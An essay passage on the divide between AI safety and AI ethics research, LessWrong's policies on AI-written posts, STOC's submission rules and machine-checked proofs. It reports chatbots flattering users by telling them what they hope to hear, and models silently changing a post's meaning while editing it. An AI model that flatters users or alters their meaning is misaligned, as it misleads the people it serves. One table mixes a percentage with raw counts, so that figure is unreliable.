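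Among researchers with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. The overall figure cannot be an average of the two because it is higher than both. Roytburg and Miller probably counted collaborations with people who work in both fields differently in the overall figure. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 per cent, combined the two subjects.

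They also traced the shortest chain of co-authors linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors appeared in 88.1 per cent of these chains. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to papers, but the results table counts authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. Yet when they shuffled the labels at random, the top 5 per cent still appeared in 86.4 per cent of the chains. A few prolific people link most research networks, so the figure is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

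Other results also suggest a smaller gap than the headline result does. About half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, though the keyword lists were loose enough to count "testing" as safety and "transparency" as ethics. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, fewer than the 21.5 per cent expected by chance. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, so ethics researchers were no closer to one another than to safety researchers.

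Co-authorship misses people who read and respond to each other's work without working together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at the texts instead. They gathered 3,555 papers, about half from two leading ethics conferences and half on safety, and had a language model score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined ideas from both.

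| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Does not engage with it | 95.4 per cent |
| Acknowledges it but works separately | 72 |
| Looks for common problems while facing disagreements | 59 |
| Attacks it | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as deliberate refusal, but their scoring cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on bias in medical software may have no reason to mention rogue AI. Most of the 95.4 per cent scored as disengaged probably reflects ordinary specialisation. The 32 hostile papers are less than 1 per cent of the total, so the quarrel takes up a far smaller share of the research literature than of the news. Hostility was more common in ethics papers, while attempts to bridge the gap or coexist were more common in safety papers.

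Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept some confrontation because it can reveal whose evidence counts and which problems get funding. They object equally to attacks that assume the founders of AI safety are malicious and to dismissals of ethics researchers as people who deny what AI can do.

### Shared demands

The harshest critics and the most pessimistic alignment researchers sometimes want the same policy. Gebru and Torres argue in their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that engineers can test a system built for a particular purpose but cannot properly test an undefined one like AGI. Yudkowsky also thinks nobody can test a superhuman AI safely before it matters. According to Brennan, Torres has supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan wondered how anyone would enforce it without the threat of force that Torres criticises Yudkowsky for accepting.

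Recent versions of the ethics critique have also relied less on the history of eugenics. Mitchell and 15 colleagues presented *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) at one of the main machine-learning conferences. It argues that chasing such a contested idea makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but find that extreme positions about superintelligence weaken the governance of AI. From the other direction, Carlini, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, asked people worried about doom to talk about nearer dangers that the public is willing to hear about.

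The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now gives safety and ethics researchers a common professional body. Roytburg and Miller addressed their study to its members and praised the association as a first act of unification, but said its calls for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They suggested joint tracks with mixed review panels. They also suggested a shared test that a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards and treated different groups of people fairly.

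## AI-written submissions and machine-checked proofs

The critics in the earlier cases wrote their own arguments, often over weeks or months, so a long critique was at least evidence that somebody cared about it. A chatbot can now write ten thousand fluent words against any alignment plan in a few minutes, but reading them takes as long as before. Mathematicians also receive far more long arguments than they used to, but computers now let them check even enormous proofs with little effort.

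### Seconds per post

LessWrong's moderators review a newcomer's first post before it appears. In an argument about the rules, one moderator linked to 12 obviously AI-written posts from the previous 12 hours and wrote, "We are drowning in this stuff." At the time, the moderators were getting about a dozen such posts a day and spending 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, or about 25 to 75 seconds each.

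LessWrong's moderators had introduced their first rules on AI writing in March 2025. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from including any AI-written text. Established users could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, left out anything they couldn't verify, and vouched for the result. The moderators suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words. At that rate, a 5,000-word critique would take at least 100 minutes, enough to read it about five times.

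In the comments under the policy, one person asked why LessWrong should care who wrote a post if it was good. Someone replied that people who can't write well usually can't judge writing well either, and that the AI-written posts the site received were much worse on average.

In spring 2026 the moderators admitted that they had enforced the rules fairly consistently against newcomers and very inconsistently against everyone else. They announced new rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must now put AI text in a labelled block that shows which model wrote it. This includes drafts that a person wrote and a model substantially edited, or that a model wrote and a person edited. Authors may still use AI for light corrections, or to find facts and arguments that they then put into their own words. A detector automatically rejects posts that look too much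 like AI writing. The moderators lowered its threshold and now apply it to established users too.

Their reason was that readers treat a post as testimony. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, "a chatbot wrote that sentence, and I'm not that confident" is a poor answer. This matters a great deal for unfamiliar arguments. Ellen could tell Mitchell Porter that he had chosen the word "needs" deliberately, which moved the conversation forward. Someone whose chatbot had picked the word could not have given that answer.

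Neel Nanda objected to the rules because he often dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose in his style, and then edits the result. By his reading, he would have had to label several of his most popular posts as AI-written, including *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The moderators told him the posts were fine, and one noted that the detector had given all of them a score of zero. The detector responds to style, so it lets through skilled writers who use AI heavily and may stop clumsy writers who use it less. But the moderators said they could not rely on authors' own judgement, because even some highly rated users were wrong about whether their AI-edited posts still expressed what they thought.

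LessWrong keeps a public page of rejected posts with the moderators' reasons. A new member who read the reasons to learn the rules wrote in *a letter to the editor* that they were surprised by how many posts had been rejected as AI-written. In one standard rejection message, the moderators advise the author to try again with a short post that makes their strongest argument, instead of a long, comprehensive essay. That is good advice for most newcomers, but a critic whose argument depends on unfamiliar concepts will find it hard to keep the post short.

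### Advice for people with a breakthrough

Many people sincerely believe that a chatbot has helped them discover something. *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* (July 2025) addresses some of them. One sign it lists is having a new framework for AI alignment, often involving evolution or recursion, that the chatbot may have recommended posting on LessWrong.

The post explains that developers train chatbots partly on which replies people like, and that a model can infer from small clues what its user hopes to hear. Someone who writes like a researcher on the verge of a discovery will get the replies an assistant would give in a film about it. The post estimates that a chatbot will call anything more coherent than a 3 out of 10 "good". Asking it to be brutally honest is no more informative, because it then attacks everything. The resulting write-up reads much the same whether or not the idea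 is good, so experienced readers stop reading when they see signs of AI prose.

The post advises people to write the idea themselves, starting with a few sentences, and to show it to other people. It suggests that LessWrong readers now find even broken English less off-putting than a chatbot's style, which is awkward for critics who write in a second language and have used AI to translate their work.

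Two months later eggsyntax, in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, suggested checks for people who have developed an idea with a chatbot. They should decide how much a second model's verdict will count, then show the work to a different model that has no memory of them, without saying whose work it is. They should not take a bad verdict back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain it away. If the idea survives, they should derive a prediction that could fail, register it publicly and run the experiment. They should wait until then to write the shortest and clearest version they can and politely ask for comments.

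Charlie Steiner replied that plenty of good science involves no hypothesis or experiment. He thought it was better to ask whether the author knows the current state of the field and has worked hard to make the idea useful to other researchers. eggsyntax agreed with most of this, but worried that people who had fooled themselves would decide they were the exception.

Another reader recognised their own project in the list of warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated". They kept working, wrote to experts and heard nothing back. They decided to prepare the work for peer review, because reviewers would have to make an honest attempt to evaluate it.

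Landry's argument is older than ChatGPT, but some of the warning signs fit it too. It combines several fields, has its own terminology and relies on evolution. A list like this helps find people whom a chatbot has flattered, but it will also pick out an outsider who has spent years developing an unusual idea alone. The experimental check doesn't suit Landry's argument well either, because nobody can run an experiment on what self-maintaining machinery will do over 500 years.

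*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* warned in 2025 that models stop being reliable as soon as anyone tries to do something original. This is no longer true in mathematics, but mathematicians who work with AI can have a computer check their results, and there is no such check for a new theory of alignment.

### Votes without reasons

A post that moderators approve can still be downvoted without explanation. In *Visionary arrogance and a criticism of LessWrong voting* (2025), a member complained of spending hours on posts that received a couple of downvotes and no comments. Once a post's total turned negative, the site seemed to show it to fewer people, and the member learned nothing about what to improve. Readers can vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, but a post has only one kind of vote, so people can make a post less visible just because they disagree.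 The member wanted the site to require downvoters to choose a reason or write at least 30 characters.

The post fell to −17 karma from 12 votes. The author had predicted that people would downvote it for being unconventional, so each downvote seemed to confirm the complaint. But some comments were useful. One reader pointed out that the opening section discussed a recommendation the author had not yet made, and the author moved the recommendation to the top. The same reader wrote that good logic does not entitle anyone to attention and that writers have to earn a reader's trust. Another commenter compared essays to food at a market, where customers don't care how long the food took to cook.

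Thirty characters take perhaps 20 seconds to write, so the 12 voters could have explained themselves in four minutes. The larger deterrent is the dispute that can follow. The first commenter had only linked to a similar discussion, but the author took the link as the reason for a downvote, suggested that this reason was illogical and downvoted the comment, then reversed the vote once the commenter explained. Readers who have been through that a few times may well stop giving reasons, or stop voting. Letting people vote separately on whether they agree with a post would take them almost no effort, and it would deal with the more serious part of the complaint.

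### How a flood hides a sound critique

Even a fair-minded reader may be right to ignore a sound critique if enough unsound ones arrive with it. Suppose a critique takes 20 hours to read properly, and a sound one would save 200 hours of misdirected work. Suppose also that before chatbots, 5 in every 100 critiques are sound, and that 80 per cent of the sound ones are well written, compared with 10 per cent of the others. After chatbots arrive, the same 5 sound critiques are among 500.

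| Situation | Share that are sound | Unsound ones that are well written | Chance that a well-written one is sound | Expected hours saved by reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 30 per cent | 59 |
| More submissions | 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 7 per cent | 15 |
| More submissions, most of them fluent | 1 per cent | 80 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 |

Before chatbots, a well-written critique was clearly worth the 20 hours it took to read. The extra submissions alone make reading one a bad use of time, and it becomes much worse when good writing no longer suggests that a critique is sound. In the last row, 400 of the 500 critiques are well written and 4 of those are sound, so reading all 400 would take 8,000 hours and save 800. A sensible reader skips them all, including the 4 sound ones, even though their writers have done nothing differently.

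A good list of references is also becoming a weaker sign that an outsider has done the reading. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), De Vaan and colleagues found that papers written with AI help cited a wider range of work, including more books, but the researchers could not tell whether the citations were appropriate. Readers will probably rely more on signs that AI can't easily produce, such as a trusted colleague's recommendation or a long record of good posts, which outside critics seldom have.

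### Five papers and a video

Theoretical computer scientists have the same problem and have tried different remedies. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, wrote that AI had made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. They feared that authors would be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers at the conference. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for the 2027 meeting, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's public list has 1,665.

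Each person may be an author on at most five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it. STOC's call for papers also asks authors to explain the main ideas and their importance within the first twelve pages, in terms that researchers outside the speciality can follow. The committee need not read past those pages, and may reject a paper outright if the explanation is too opaque.

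That last rule could apply to critiques of alignment research almost unchanged. Even in a field where proofs settle most disputes, the organisers decided that reviewers should not have to search for the main idea of a badly written paper that might be correct. Landry's sceptics asked him for much the same thing.

Limiting submissions would do little about newcomers who each post once, but it might have stopped Ellen from sharing the unpolished posts she regretted. A critic allowed only one submission would have more reason to test a draft on a few readers first.

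The video is the most interesting requirement. Someone who understands their paper can record it in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't must either learn the material or bluff for half an hour. A live conversation would be even harder to fake, and a critic could offer one to any researcher willing to spend the time. But Landry would easily pass that test, since he has answered Ellen's questions for three hours and Jim Rutt's on a podcast. Being able to explain an argument shows that its author understands it, but the argument can still be wrong.

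The test could still help by reducing the number of critiques to read. If every sound critic in the example above passed it, it would have to stop about 91 per cent of the unsound ones before the remaining well-written critiques were worth reading. A half-hour video might screen out that many of the people who had pasted in a chatbot's theory, but probably not of those who had spent years on their own theory.

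Unlike the forums, STOC also has 99 committee members who have agreed to assess submissions. Even with only one member per paper, each would handle about 17. Nobody has a similar duty to read critiques of alignment, which is why the reader with the unanswered project turned to peer review.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Someone reading one line every second, day and night, would need about 197 days to read it all. If the reader missed a mistake in one line per million, 17 mistakes would remain.

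But nobody had to read the proof to trust it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step of a proof against basic logical axioms. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. A twenty-step argument in prose may lose two-thirds of its readers, but the length of this proof did not affect whether people could trust it.

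They did have to trust the checker, and Lean has had bugs, so the communities ran the proof through several independent checkers written in different programming languages. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof.

They also had to trust the definitions, because a program can correctly prove a weaker statement than its author announces. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* describes how the communities checked that Alpöge had proved the expected theorem. Mathematicians had already worked out what that theorem should say. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported adding a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. People therefore had to judge for themselves only a short statement and the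 definitions it relies on.

Machine checking gives mathematicians an unusually fair way to decide what to read. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that when people write to Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, claiming to have proved a conjecture, he tells them to check it in Lean first. An unknown amateur with a correct proof can pass that test as well as a professor can, regardless of writing style. Putting a proof into Lean is also getting faster. De Moura recalls that Kevin Buzzard had planned to spend five years doing this for Fermat's Last Theorem, and that AI then did it in 11 days.

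Checking a proof doesn't explain it. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and he wants to simplify the argument. According to the reading notes in *llm research*, Tao has argued that a great many proofs that nobody reads or understands would solve problems without benefiting mathematicians much.

An OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to many problems, but experts still had to work to understand the proof. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson describes how Dana Moshkovitz studied it with several leading specialists and an AI model before giving long talks on it. People can therefore be sure that a theorem is true before almost anyone can explain why. Ellen had the opposite experience with Porter, who could restate the argument but still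 doubted it.

### What a checker leaves open

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. De Moura says that checkers built by community members accepted the proof, but mathematicians were still discussing whether it answers the original question. Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but people have to decide whether the definitions are the right ones.

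Disputes over alignment are mostly of this second kind. Lean could immediately certify the earlier calculation of how many copies of a harmful component a control system must remove, but nobody doubts that calculation. Landry and his critics disagree about how many copies a real control system would catch, which the proof doesn't cover.

Similarly, Russell and LeCun both accepted the mathematics of the coffee robot. Rutt did not dispute Rice's theorem, only its relevance to engineering. Critics could also dispute the relevance of the uncontrollability model that Sandberg agreed to help build, even if every step of it is correct.

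A proof checker might still make a critique easier to read. Lean requires the author to define words like "needs" and "control" and to state every assumption. Suppose that 15 of the 20 steps in a critique are pure logic and a computer checks them. A reader with a 95 per cent chance of following each step would then have to follow only 5, and the chance of following the whole argument would rise from 36 to 77 per cent. Checking the logic would not make the premises more likely to be true, however. If the other 5 steps are independent claims about the world, each 80 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them hold is about 33 per cent.

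A definition can also be precise but irrelevant. A critic could define "control" so strictly that no system counts as controllable, then prove that AGI would be uncontrollable. The proof would pass every check, even though the same definition makes a thermostat uncontrollable. Noticing the problem takes knowledge of the subject, but it should be easier to notice in one explicit definition than in 517 pages of metaphysics.

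### Asking a chatbot to explain

If the premises need human judgement, AI might at least help people to understand them. Some researchers already use it this way. For its 2026 meeting, STOC ran the *Experimental Program*, which offered authors comments on their papers from a version of Google's Gemini before submission. In a comment on Woodruff's *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, Mitchell Porter, presumably the one who paraphrased Ellen's argument, wrote that he regularly asked Claude specific questions about new papers. One LessWrong member asked a chatbot what a typical alignment researcher would think of a draft, and reported that the draft was now much better and still unpublished.

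These uses are promising, but they don't show whether a reader who relies on AI ends up with the author's argument. A physics paper or a proof uses concepts that appear in thousands of other texts, whereas Landry's concepts appear in very few. A model might do what the alignment researchers did and turn "the machinery will converge on its needs" into a claim about what machines want. LessWrong's moderators have seen a milder form of this, in which a model editing a post adds qualifications and swaps words until the meaning has changed without the author noticing. AIChE cites a study in which AI tools for legal research gave false information, or cited a real source for something it did not support, between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a newcomer would find the second kind of error especially hard to notice.

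A chatbot's smooth summary could also make misreading worse. Putting a strange argument into the reader's own vocabulary could raise their confidence more than their accuracy, as a familiar-sounding language did for the Italians. A reader who feels sure of having understood may then not ask the critic anything.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving some readers a critique, others an AI summary of it, and others the critique along with a chatbot they can question. Each reader would then restate the argument and say how confident they were, and the critic would mark the restatements without knowing which group they came from. Until someone does this for arguments like Landry's, a careful reader can send the critic a chatbot's summary and ask what it got wrong.
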